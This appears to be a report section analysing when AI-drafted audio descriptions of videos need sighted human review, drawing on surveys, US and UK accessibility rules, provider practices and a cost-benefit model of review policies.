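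Sighted reviewers can also misjudge how much detail is useful. *Sightation Counts* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of diagram descriptions, points out that annotators and users often have different needs. In the ViDscribe study, the average length that participants chose fell from 48 words to 33 over the week, and some complained that longer descriptions contained "AI fluff". A sighted reviewer who added every visible detail to those descriptions could have made them less useful.

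## When critical information needs review before release

Blind and low-vision people who use AI descriptions are more than twice as likely as sighted users to report that an AI mistake has hurt them. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyzed a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) survey that included 622 US adults who use AI to describe pictures or videos or to read text aloud. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users with other disabilities and 9% of nondisabled users.

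Hanuschock and Silverman quote two cases. One person used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader couldn't read, and got information that would have led to serious filing mistakes. Another asked for the directions on a tube of topical medication, and the AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Neither was harmed, because the first person checked with a human and the error in the second case was obvious. If the medication had come as tablets, the same answer would have sounded reasonable.

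The 21% is self-reported, and the published results don't show how serious most of the mistakes were. Blind and low-vision people also used these tools more often (51% at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users), so they would run into more harmful mistakes even if each description carried the same risk for everyone.

The survey is also mostly about print and pictures. Among blind and low-vision users, 93% used AI to read text and 39% used it to describe videos. The results don't break down harm by type of use, and neither of the quoted cases involved a video. The main experiments on audio description measured errors, editing times and ratings, not injuries. Without a known injury rate, the case for reviewing critical information in videos depends on what a false line could lead a listener to do.

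### Four questions about a detail

The tax and medication cases suggest four questions for deciding which details need a sighted check before release:

1. Could a listener act on the detail?
2. Would a mistake cause serious or irreversible harm?
3. Does the original soundtrack give the same detail?
4. Could the listener check it some other way in time?

A sighted reviewer should check a detail before release if a listener could act on it, a mistake could do serious harm, and neither the soundtrack nor a timely check would reveal the mistake before it did harm. The wrong folding instruction that most novice editors missed doesn't need this review, because following it would at worst spoil a sheet of paper.

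The soundtrack protects a listener from an error in the description only if it gives the whole detail. If a nurse in the video says "Fill it to here," the listener still doesn't know the dose. Being able to check also helps little if the listener, unlike the person with the tube, has no reason to doubt what they heard.

These questions apply to what is on the screen rather than to the draft, which may leave out the most important detail. The AFB survey also covered automatic captions, and one participant wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." Someone therefore has to watch the video to find its critical details. Its creator usually knows which numbers and warnings matter and could mark them in advance.

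The table applies the questions to invented details from four kinds of video, and to an error from Scribit.pro's test, in which GPT-4o described a closing curtain as opening. A listener could act on any of these details except the curtain.

| Video | What the screen shows | Possible harm | Is it in the soundtrack? | Can the listener check in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A nurse fills an oral syringe to the 2.5 ml line | A child gets the wrong dose | No | Yes, by calling a pharmacist, but only if the dose sounds wrong |
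| Emergency broadcast | A map of the streets to evacuate | Injury or death | No, a film is playing | Probably not |
| Recipe | The words "Contains peanuts" | A severe allergic reaction | No | Only by asking about every ingredient |
| Lecture | An arrow to the part of a neuron that receives signals | A wrong answer in an exam | Partly | Usually, in a textbook or by asking the lecturer |
| Film drama | A curtain closes | None, but the story changes | Perhaps | Nothing depends on checking quickly |

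The medicine video should not be released until someone has compared every dose and instruction in the description with the picture. That person should know the subject, because the accessibility professionals in Raees and colleagues' study did little to question AI descriptions of unfamiliar figures. A second person should check the dose separately, because even the professional describers in the Zurich study often failed to mark the same wrong action twice.

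In an emergency, waiting for a reviewer can also do harm, because an accurate description of a flood map is useless if it arrives after the road has flooded. It is probably safest for someone at the station to write a short text as soon as the map appears on screen and have a synthetic voice read it.

A platform should check a recipe's allergens, safe cooking temperatures and warnings about hot oil before release. It could reasonably wait until later to correct a description that leaves out the baking powder, because that mistake would only spoil the fritters.

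Whether the description of the lecture diagram needs review before release depends on what students have to do with the diagram. A student watching the clip during a timed test can't ask the lecturer about a confusing description, as a student reviewing notes could. A wrong description also keeps the lecture from teaching what it is meant to, so a university should check the descriptions of any diagrams a course depends on before the course begins.

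By the same standard, the curtain is critical to the film, although an error about it won't hurt anyone. Releasing a clearly labeled draft description is reasonable if the film would otherwise have none and someone corrects the draft later. A listener who would rather wait for a reliable version could fairly disagree.

Genre is only a rough guide to risk. The factual programs that RNIB chose as low-risk for the Surrey study included *DIY SOS* and *Gardeners' World*. A viewer might copy a building technique or the amount of weedkiller a gardener measures out, so an error in describing either is riskier than an error in describing most films.

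### What the rules require

None of the four requirements in the table calls for a person to review a description, and only the one for emergencies calls for accuracy.

| Requirement | What must exist | Must it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), criterion 1.2.5 | Audio description for prerecorded video with sound | Not stated |
| US rule for state and local government websites | Content that meets WCAG 2.1 Level AA, which includes criterion 1.2.5 | Not stated |
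| US broadcast rule | 87.5 hours of described programs per quarter from each station covered | Not stated |
| US emergency-information rule | Critical details spoken in full at least twice | Yes, but a waiver covers maps and other graphics |

WCAG, W3C's technical standard for websites, has three levels (A, AA and AAA). Lewis (2023) explains in *How to create audio descriptions for accessible YouTube videos* that Level AA requires a description for all prerecorded videos with audio. A description that gives the wrong dose arguably falls short of W3C's general guidance that descriptions convey what people need to understand the content. But an organization that only checks whether a description track exists won't notice the error.

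Level AA also allows some omissions. Only Level AAA requires extended description, which pauses the video to make room for more narration. If the nurse talks throughout the demonstration and leaves no room to mention the 2.5 ml line, the description may omit the dose and still meet AA.

The US Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 Level AA in 2024 for state and local governments, including public schools and universities. *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the compliance deadline back a year, to April 26, 2027 for governments serving 50,000 people or more and to April 26, 2028 for smaller governments and special districts (local bodies with a specific function).

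The Department of Justice delayed the deadline partly because generative AI "does not yet reliably automate" the work of making content accessible at scale. It also cites a congressman who argued that science and mathematics materials need human oversight, but it did not require review. An association of schools had warned that the original dates could lead to "procedural box-checking". Publishing an AI draft that nobody has watched with the video would be an easy way to do that.

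Hospitals and clinics may face a different deadline. Mondaq's *DOJ Extends Public Entities Compliance Deadline for ADA-Related Website Accessibility* (2026) notes that the Department of Health and Human Services set its own deadline of May 2026 for organizations it funds. When the article came out in April, it was unclear whether that department would also extend its deadline.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the amount of description on television, so a station could comply even if its descriptions were full of errors. According to the FCC's *Audio Description*, the 87.5-hour requirement applies to local affiliates of ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC. It reached the 120 largest television markets in January 2026 and will cover all 210 by 2035.

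The FCC has been reluctant to regulate quality. *Recommendation of the Federal Communications Commission Disability Advisory Committee* (2020) gives advice on writing, voicing and mixing, but the committee did not intend it as the basis for any rule. It notes concerns that quality standards might conflict with the First Amendment, and it leaves the final say over a description to the program's creators. 3Play Media, a company that sells audio description, says that several US laws require it but none sets a minimum quality.

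RNIB reports that British broadcasters must describe at least 10% of their output, and that the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and Sky have volunteered to reach 20%. Those figures also concern quantity, but the British regulator, Ofcom, has an access code that the FCC's committee lists among its sources on how to write descriptions. The provider Tape Territory, in *Audio description and closed captioning, from $6.50/min*, says a clause of the European accessibility standard EN 301 549 calls for a separable description track. That clause is about delivery, so a track could meet it and still contain false lines. Canada's regulator, the CRTC, asked in its 2024 *Consultation about described video and audio description* whether it should impose quality standards.

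### Emergency information

The FCC's emergency rule is stricter because people have to act on the information. Its critical details include the areas affected, evacuation routes, shelters and road closures. When a station shows these details during ordinary programming, it must also provide them on a secondary audio stream, the extra soundtrack that normally carries audio description. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adopts Rules Requiring Emergency Information Provided During Non-News Programming* (2013) reports that the spoken version must convey them "accurately and effectively". The spoken version must also describe graphics such as maps, though it need not repeat on-screen text word for word.

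Broadcasters have never had to comply with the part about maps, apart from brief gaps between waivers. The FCC's *Accessible Emergency Information, and Apparatus Requirements for Emergency Information and Video Description* (2026) reports seven waivers since 2015. The latest runs until November 29, 2027, unless the agency rules sooner. Broadcasters say that software can read text aloud but cannot yet describe a moving radar map accurately and in time. In April 2026 the FCC proposed letting stations instead show a line of scrolling text with the same information as the map and have it read aloud.

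The FCC could have required staff to describe the maps themselves, but it worries that some stations would then stop showing them. When a waiver lapsed in November 2024, the National Association of Broadcasters reported that many large station groups had taken their maps off the air. But the association had identified no case in which a station needed the waiver in its six quarterly reports up to then, and the FCC notes that it did not explain why stations removed the maps. The lapse shows that some broadcasters will drop graphics to avoid legal risk, but it does not show that describing them by hand is too hard.

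Bridge Multimedia told the FCC that its Weather Brain system can turn maps into audio using "AI with human review". The FCC asked for comments on whether a system that needs human review would count as a technical solution. Reviewing each map takes time, but the FCC's rule exists so that people can rely on what they hear. A fair test would measure both the delay and the number of errors the reviewer removes.

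### What blind people's organizations want

The American Council of the Blind (ACB) and AFB joined broadcasters in requesting some of the earlier waivers. By 2023 they opposed another extension because they saw too little effort to find a solution, and they asked that people describe the graphics in the meantime. They have since tentatively supported the scrolling-text proposal, provided the text contains the same critical details as the map.

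The American Council of the Blind's *ACB, AFB and the Accessibility Coalition Recommendations re FCC Audible Crawl Rule* (2026) proposes two tests for that. A blind viewer should be able to make the same safety decision as a sighted viewer who sees the map. If the map were missing, the text should tell a sighted viewer enough to understand the emergency and respond.

Both tests would be useful for other videos. A producer could read the description of the medicine video to a sighted colleague who hasn't seen it, then ask what dose they would give. If the colleague can't answer, the description has left out something critical. If they answer "25 ml", the producer can tell that the dose is wrong only by comparing it with what a sighted viewer would give.

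The American Council of the Blind and its partners also want stations to repeat warnings every minute, whereas the broadcasters' draft guidance recommends running the text at least every 10 to 15 minutes. The groups would accept manual, automated or hybrid systems, as long as the information is accurate, timely and sufficient for someone to act on.

The American Council of the Blind's *Guidelines for the Use of Text to Speech (TTS)* call for human experts, including blind and low-vision professionals, to review all description that uses a synthetic voice. Under the guidelines, producers should also tell audiences when they use a synthetic voice and never choose one purely to save money. The guidelines are the council's policy and do not bind producers. The FCC's requirements for synthetic voices are legally binding but narrower. In emergency information, the voice must be intelligible and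 correctly pronounce names, such as those of shelters and streets.

The disclosure in the American Council of the Blind (ACB) guidelines covers synthetic voices but not AI-written scripts, so it doesn't apply when an actor reads a script that a VLM wrote. The guidelines also require experts to check the content as well as the sound, and blind people to take part in quality control of the scripts. If a producer follows them, an AI script read by a synthetic voice will get a human review, though not necessarily because AI wrote it. None of the ACB's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) deals with AI-written scripts.

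The blind and partially sighted people in RNIB's study welcomed AI description if it meant that more programs would be described, but all of them agreed that human review remains essential. The professional describers RNIB consulted agreed. RNIB suggests that AI could eventually draft scripts for older, low-risk programs or check consistency between episodes, but thinks the technology needs more work before anyone can rely on it.

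These organizations also want more description. The National Federation of the Blind opposed delaying the US website rule, arguing that a delay would harm disabled people. In *ACB Applauds the Reintroduction of the Communications, Video, and Technology Accessibility Act* (2026), the American Council of the Blind supports a bill, reintroduced that April, that would strengthen description requirements for television and streaming. If lawmakers require more description without requiring accuracy, producers will have more reason to publish unreviewed drafts.

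### What services do now

YouDescribe, a volunteer platform for describing online videos, uses AI drafts because its volunteers can't keep up. *Northeastern's AI vision language models provide descriptions*, from Northeastern University, reports that the platform has 3,000 volunteer describers, but that only 7% of the videos on its wishlist have descriptions. Sighted volunteers can edit the drafts. Blind and low-vision users can rate and comment on descriptions, and low-vision users can also correct mistakes in the editing interface.

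Those corrections depend on someone noticing the mistake. In Northeastern University's example, a listener hears flapping in a forest documentary and asks what it was. The university does not say in its account whether people can listen to a draft before a volunteer reviews it, or whether the platform labels unreviewed drafts.

Large streaming companies publish more about the quality they want than about who checks it. Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* lists required practices meant to convey information that is "plot-critical" or essential to a character. Amazon's Prime Video discussed the quality of scripts, voices and mixing at an American Council of the Blind event, and its stated goal is to make good description as common as captions. The council's summary, *Audio Description at Prime Video* (2024), doesn't mention who reviews the scripts or whether AI writes any of them.

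Tape Territory is unusually open about its process among commercial providers. It says AI writes every line and a person reviews each one before delivery. A synthetic voice reads the script unless the client pays for a human narrator. The company calls review "the part that cannot be automated", but it doesn't say what training its reviewers have, whether any are blind, or how many errors they catch.

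Clients also get a report on how well the description meets the standards. It covers placement, coverage, pace, loudness, track structure and flags, but not factual accuracy, unless the flags include it. The sign-off lines are blank for the client's own reviewer, who receives a list of the description's lines with their times and can request two rounds of corrections within 30 days. A hospital that ordered a description of the medicine video should have a nurse or pharmacist use that list to check every dose against the picture before signing.

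Tape Territory also gives the correct government compliance dates, but its claim that every prerecorded video from a public body needs a description track is too broad, because the Justice Department's rule exempts some web content.

Other companies promote AI description with varying amounts of human involvement. 3Play Media's *The 3Play Way* (2025) presented its service to universities. McLaughlin, Hu and colleagues (2024) described a system that automates everything from transcript to final mix in *A Fully AI Approach to Descriptive Video Accessibility*. They also demonstrated automatic quality scoring, but acknowledged that AI still struggled in some respects. A publisher could use such a system to release a description that no person has checked against the video.

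Listeners can't tell from the voice whether that has happened. Tape Territory explains its use of AI to buyers on its sales page, but doesn't say there whether the finished track includes a notice for listeners. A label that says only "AI-generated" would be ambiguous, because it could refer to the voice, the script or both. A more useful label would show who or what wrote the script and whether a sighted person has checked it against the video. For example, "Script written by AI and not checked against the video" would give a parent a reason to call a pharmacist before measuring out the dose.

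## The cost of review compared with the risk of errors

Reviewing a good AI-drafted description of a two-minute video costs about $7 if the reviewer earns $30 an hour and takes 14 minutes, as novices did in the editing study by Do and colleagues. That is cheap if the video shows how much medicine to give a child. It may be a poor use of money if the worst outcome is a badly folded paper dog and the reviewer will probably miss the error anyway.

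### What description costs

The public cost estimates are old. A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order in the Federal Register (2017) estimates that describing an hour of television costs between $2,562.50 and $4,202.50, or about $43 to $70 a minute. The FCC took broadcasters' figures from 2013 and raised them by 2.5% in line with wages, although one commenter said that production costs had fallen. The FCC's *Video Description* (2023) adds that costs held steady from 2017 to 2019, but no commenter on that rule supplied a newer figure. The British regulator has hourly estimates from industry, but the government withheld them as commercially sensitive from the Department for Culture, Media & Sport's *Video-on-Demand Accessibility* (2023), an assessment of rules for streaming services.

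Public bodies pay much less for online video. The State of Maine's *Appendix A Cost Sheet* lists description at $8.50 a minute until the end of 2026. 3Play Media's *Cost Data*, a price sheet for Minnesota, lists the same rate for delivery in five business days. The company charges $7 under its California contract and $7.25 in Wisconsin, instead of its list price of $9. The describer that the University of Michigan recommends charges $15 to $18 a minute with a ten-minute minimum, so a two-minute video ordered alone costs at least $150.

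| What the buyer gets | Price per minute of video | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Television description | $43–$70 | FCC estimate, 2017 |
| Conventional description | $15–$75 | 3Play Media's range across providers |
| Description at an educational rate | $15–$18 | University of Michigan |
| Standard description for public bodies | $7–$8.50 | California, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Maine |
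| Extended description for public bodies | $10.25–$13.50 | Wisconsin, California, Minnesota |
| AI script reviewed by a person, synthetic voice | $6.50–$11.50 | Tape Territory |
| AI script reviewed by a person, human voice | $18 | Tape Territory |

The FCC's figure predates AI drafting, so it reflects the price of human-written descriptions. It is unclear from the contract rates whether a person or a model wrote the script. None of these prices isolates the cost of review, because they also cover the voice and the finished track. Tape Territory's standard description costs $7.50 with a synthetic voice and $18 with a human one, so a human narrator adds $10.50, more than the full price of the synthetic-voice version.

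Editing time is a better basis for estimating the cost of review. Paying the average novice in Do and colleagues' study $30 an hour would have cost $7 per video with a guided draft, about $15.50 with an unguided draft and $19.20 with a blank page. A nurse or a professional describer would cost more. For film drama, review could cost more than writing from scratch if the Dutch professionals who expected rewriting to take longer were right.

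Tape Territory doesn't sell unreviewed drafts, and the states' price lists don't price them separately. But the price of a draft doesn't affect the decision to review, because the publisher pays for the draft either way.

These differences become large for a big backlog. The University of Houston-Downtown sought a supplier for 1,378 minutes of extended description and 650 minutes of standard description, all due within three to four months. The work would cost about $18,800 at the Wisconsin rates and $142,000 at the FCC's highest estimate. If the university had AI drafts, novices could review them in about 237 hours, for $7,100. But the material includes scientific and technical language, and novices might well miss the errors that matter most to students.

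### When a review pays for itself

A review pays for itself when the errors it removes would have cost listeners more than the review does:

(m × d − i) × N × L > C

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Expected number of consequential errors in the draft | 1 |
| d | Chance that the review corrects one of them | 5/8 or 1/13 |
| i | Consequential errors that the review adds | 0 |
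| N | Number of listeners | To be found |
| L | Average loss per listener from one error | $1 |
| C | Cost of the review | $7 |

On average, a reviewer who catches a share d of a draft's m errors removes m × d errors and introduces i new ones. Each error causes a loss of L for each of N listeners. Five of eight editors restored the missing baking powder to a guided draft, and at that catch rate the review is worth its cost if the description has more than 11.2 listeners. Only one editor in 13 corrected the 45-degree turn in the origami video, and at that rate the review is worth its cost only with more than 91 listeners.

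Both thresholds are rough because so few people edited each draft. The 95% intervals for the catch rates give a range of 8 to 23 listeners for the baking powder error and 21 to about 510 for the turn error. The thresholds also assume that every draft has one consequential error, which may be too pessimistic. If only one draft in ten has one, m is 0.1 and the thresholds rise to 112 and 910 listeners.

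Errors that reviewers add matter most when the catch rate is low. Suppose one reviewer in 13 corrects the wrong turn, but one in ten introduces an equally serious mistake. Review then makes the description worse on average, and the total harm grows with the audience. The study by Do and colleagues doesn't give a value for i.

The savings from review should also be calculated separately for each kind of error. For example, a draft might omit an ingredient, which costs each listener $1, and give a wrong dose, which costs each listener $1,000. If reviewers catch the missing ingredient five times in eight and the wrong dose one time in 13, review saves about $78 per listener. Multiplying the average catch rate by the combined loss of $1,001 gives $351, which is too high because reviewers catch the wrong dose far less often than the average rate implies.

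### Large losses and losses without a price

For a single listener, a $7 review is worth its cost if the error would cost that person more than $11.20 on average at the higher catch rate, or $91 at the lower one. This expected loss, L, accounts for the chance that the listener acts on the error. If one parent in a hundred would give the wrong dose and the harm would cost $20,000, L is $200. Review is then worth its cost for one parent, even if only one reviewer in 13 would notice the mistake.

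Even after review, the dose will be wrong 12 times out of 13, so a review can easily be worth $7 and still leave a description that nobody should release.

Whether review is worth its cost depends largely on the value chosen for L. In 2017 the FCC calculated how many viewers would justify describing an hour of television. It started from a cable industry estimate that an hour of programming is worth $0.26 to a viewer, and assumed that blind viewers get 75% of that value without description, so description adds 6.5 cents per viewer. An hour that costs $4,202.50 to describe therefore needs 64,654 viewers, which was less than 1% of Americans with visual impairments. On the same basis, reviewing an hour of drafts at $3.50 a minute would need about 3,200 viewers, even if errors made the unreviewed description worthless.

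The FCC used the $0.26 figure only to show that even a low value was enough, and it did not make its own estimate of what description is worth. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport valued access to streaming at the average subscription price, £7.49 a month. It could not value reduced isolation separately. It left extra audio description out of the benefit calculation because services on average already exceeded the 10% target.

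Neither method would capture what a student loses when a false description of a diagram makes them doubt their own understanding. What people are willing to pay also depends on what they can afford. Because the rule multiplies by N, a lecture with one blind student would usually rank behind a popular music video, although that student has as much right to an accurate lecture as anyone else in the room.

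The publisher pays for review, but errors mostly harm listeners. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport similarly says that access services in general raise a streaming company's costs without bringing in much revenue. Regulation can give the company a reason to pay for review. Lewis Silkin's *Media Act update Ofcom consults on content standards and accessibility codes* (2026) reports that under Ofcom's draft code, poor-quality description would not count toward a large streaming service's 10% quota. If the final code treats false statements as poor quality, a service that skips review could lose credit for descriptions that contain them.

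### Extra reviewers and directed checks

A publisher could pay more novices to check the same draft. The table shows the chance that at least one of them catches the error if they work independently.

| Reviewers | Cost | Wrong turn (1/13 each) | Missing baking powder (5/8 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | 8% | 63% |
| 2 | $14 | 15% | 86% |
| 3 | $21 | 21% | 95% |
| 5 | $35 | 33% | 99% |
| 29 | $203 | 90% | Over 99% |

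Two or three reviewers are enough for the baking powder error. A fifth reviewer costs $7 and raises the chance of catching the wrong turn error by only 5.6 percentage points. That is worth paying for if the error would cost the whole audience more than about $125.

Real reviewers would probably do worse, especially if each starts from the previous person's version, as in the collaborative mode of Do and colleagues' editor. Giving everyone the original draft avoids this, but then someone has to reconcile their answers. A majority vote among five reviewers would correct the wrong turn only 0.4% of the time, since at least three would have to notice it. Rewatching any moment where reviewers disagree about a fact is a better approach.

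An expert may be better value than three novices. At an assumed $90 an hour, 14 minutes of an expert's time costs the same $21, so the expert is the better choice if they would catch the error more than 21% of the time. A nurse would probably catch a wrong dose that often, as would a neuroscience teacher checking the description of a neuron diagram. For an error in describing a turn of the paper, knowledge of origami may help less than being told to check the angle.

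In a directed check, the reviewer stops at every number, direction, name, step in a sequence and piece of on-screen text, and compares it with the description. If this took five minutes and cost $2.50, it would need to catch the wrong turn only about 3% of the time to be as cost-effective as an ordinary edit.

The editing studies by Do, Cheema, Yuksel and their colleagues did not compare a directed check with ordinary editing, so the share of errors a directed check would catch is uncertain. Khedia and colleagues' work on general video captions suggests that a directed check may help, because their annotators recorded more camera mistakes when the form included a question about the camera.

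A directed check would also miss any error that isn't on the list. For example, checking only numbers and names would miss Marta's imaginary safety glasses. Wrong actions were among the most common errors in the Zurich study, so the list should at least include actions that affect safety.

### What waiting costs

Volunteers' time is free to the platform but scarce. On YouDescribe, 92.5% of the videos that users had requested still had no description in 2025, consistent with the 7% completion rate reported by Northeastern University. In 100 hours, volunteers could review AI drafts for about 428 two-minute videos at 14 minutes each, or write descriptions from scratch for 156 at 38.4 minutes each. Reviewing drafts therefore lets the same volunteers describe about 272 more videos, but each hour spent on second reviews delays the first review of about four other videos.

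Customers in Minnesota can also pay an extra $4 a minute to get descriptions in one business day instead of five. That adds $8 for a two-minute video, slightly more than the estimated cost of reviewing it. Demand for quick work may grow as larger public bodies approach their April 2027 Department of Justice deadline.

A flawed description is better than none if its value exceeds the harm its errors do. Suppose 100 people want to watch a video. Twenty of them would watch during the wait for a reviewer and wouldn't come back later. An error-free description is worth $2 to each listener, the draft has one consequential error, and a $7 review has a 5/8 chance of correcting it. The table gives the total value to listeners minus the cost of review.

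| Choice | Error costs each listener $1 | Error costs each listener $10 |
|---|---|---|
| No description | $0 | $0 |
| Release the draft and never review it | $100 | −$800 |
| Release the draft now and review it later | $143 | −$307 |
| Review before release | $123 | −$147 |

The 20 early viewers are better off with the draft if the error costs $1, but better off with no description if it costs $10. At $10, one review before release is still not enough, because a reviewer misses the error three times in eight. Three independent reviewers with the same catch rate would bring the total to about $97.

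The comparison between the invented dollar values matters more than the values themselves. Releasing a description immediately helps early viewers only if its benefit to them outweighs the harm from its errors. That is plausible for a dance video but very unlikely for a video about medicine.

### Four release policies

The next table compares four policies for 1,000 two-minute videos, assuming that 100 contain critical information and that a review takes 14 minutes. Under review by risk, a sighted person watches each video once to sort it, overlooks one critical video in ten, and sends the other critical videos to two reviewers. Under review on request, listeners request review of 5% of the videos, regardless of risk.

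| Policy | Hours of work | Cost at $30 an hour | Critical videos released without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 233 | $7,000 | 0 |
| Review by risk | 75 | $2,260 | 10 |
| Review on request | 12 | $350 | 95 |
| Label and release without review | 0 | $0 | 100 |

Labeled release lets people use descriptions without waiting for review. The Dutch listeners in *The (Im)possibilities of AI for the production of audio description* called AI description of films fragmentary and disruptive, but also "better than nothing". Listeners who know that nobody has checked a script can decide whether to use it, and many would reasonably choose an imperfect description of a comedy over no description. However, a publisher may never review a description it has already released, and when a video contains critical information, a label leaves listeners to check facts they can't see.

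When review is done on request, reviewers spend their time on descriptions that at least one person wants checked. A listener who asks before watching can also explain what they need, such as the exact quantities in a recipe. Review on request works much less well if listeners have to hear the draft first and report a problem, because a plausible false line gives them no reason to ask. Requests also follow popularity, even where mistakes would do no harm. When Northeastern University wrote about YouDescribe, the video at the top of the site's wishlist for descriptions was BTS's 2020 pop song "Dynamite", and an error about the dancing would not have harmed any of the many fans who heard it.

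In the system that Do and colleagues built, a request starts the drafting software. When the draft is ready, the software emails the requester a link to the editor and makes the draft visible to every user of the platform. Users may therefore see a draft that nobody has checked. A platform that offers review on request should show whether anyone has reviewed a draft.

Reviewing everything is the easiest policy to explain and the closest to what the blind and partially sighted people in RNIB's study wanted. It doesn't require predicting which videos are dangerous. Large broadcasters can also afford it. The FCC estimated in 2017 that 75 more hours of fully produced description a year would cost a network about $315,000, roughly 0.01% of a broadcast network's programming costs.

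On a volunteer platform, the same policy would leave most requested videos without description for a long time. Reviewers would also spend the same 14 minutes on the medicine video as on the music video. Listeners might then trust a dose in a "human-reviewed" description more than they should, even though an ordinary edit may have had little chance of catching a mistake in it.

In the example, review by risk costs about a third as much and assigns a second reviewer to each critical video it identifies. That makes it the best of the four options for a platform with a long backlog, especially if low-risk drafts are published with a label in the meantime. Its weakness is sorting videos by risk, because genre is an unreliable guide and a model that left a warning out of the draft may also miss it when judging the risk. The example therefore includes the cost of having a person watch every video.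 Platforms could miss fewer critical videos by asking uploaders to mark doses, warnings and essential steps, or by letting listeners request a review of anything they plan to act on.
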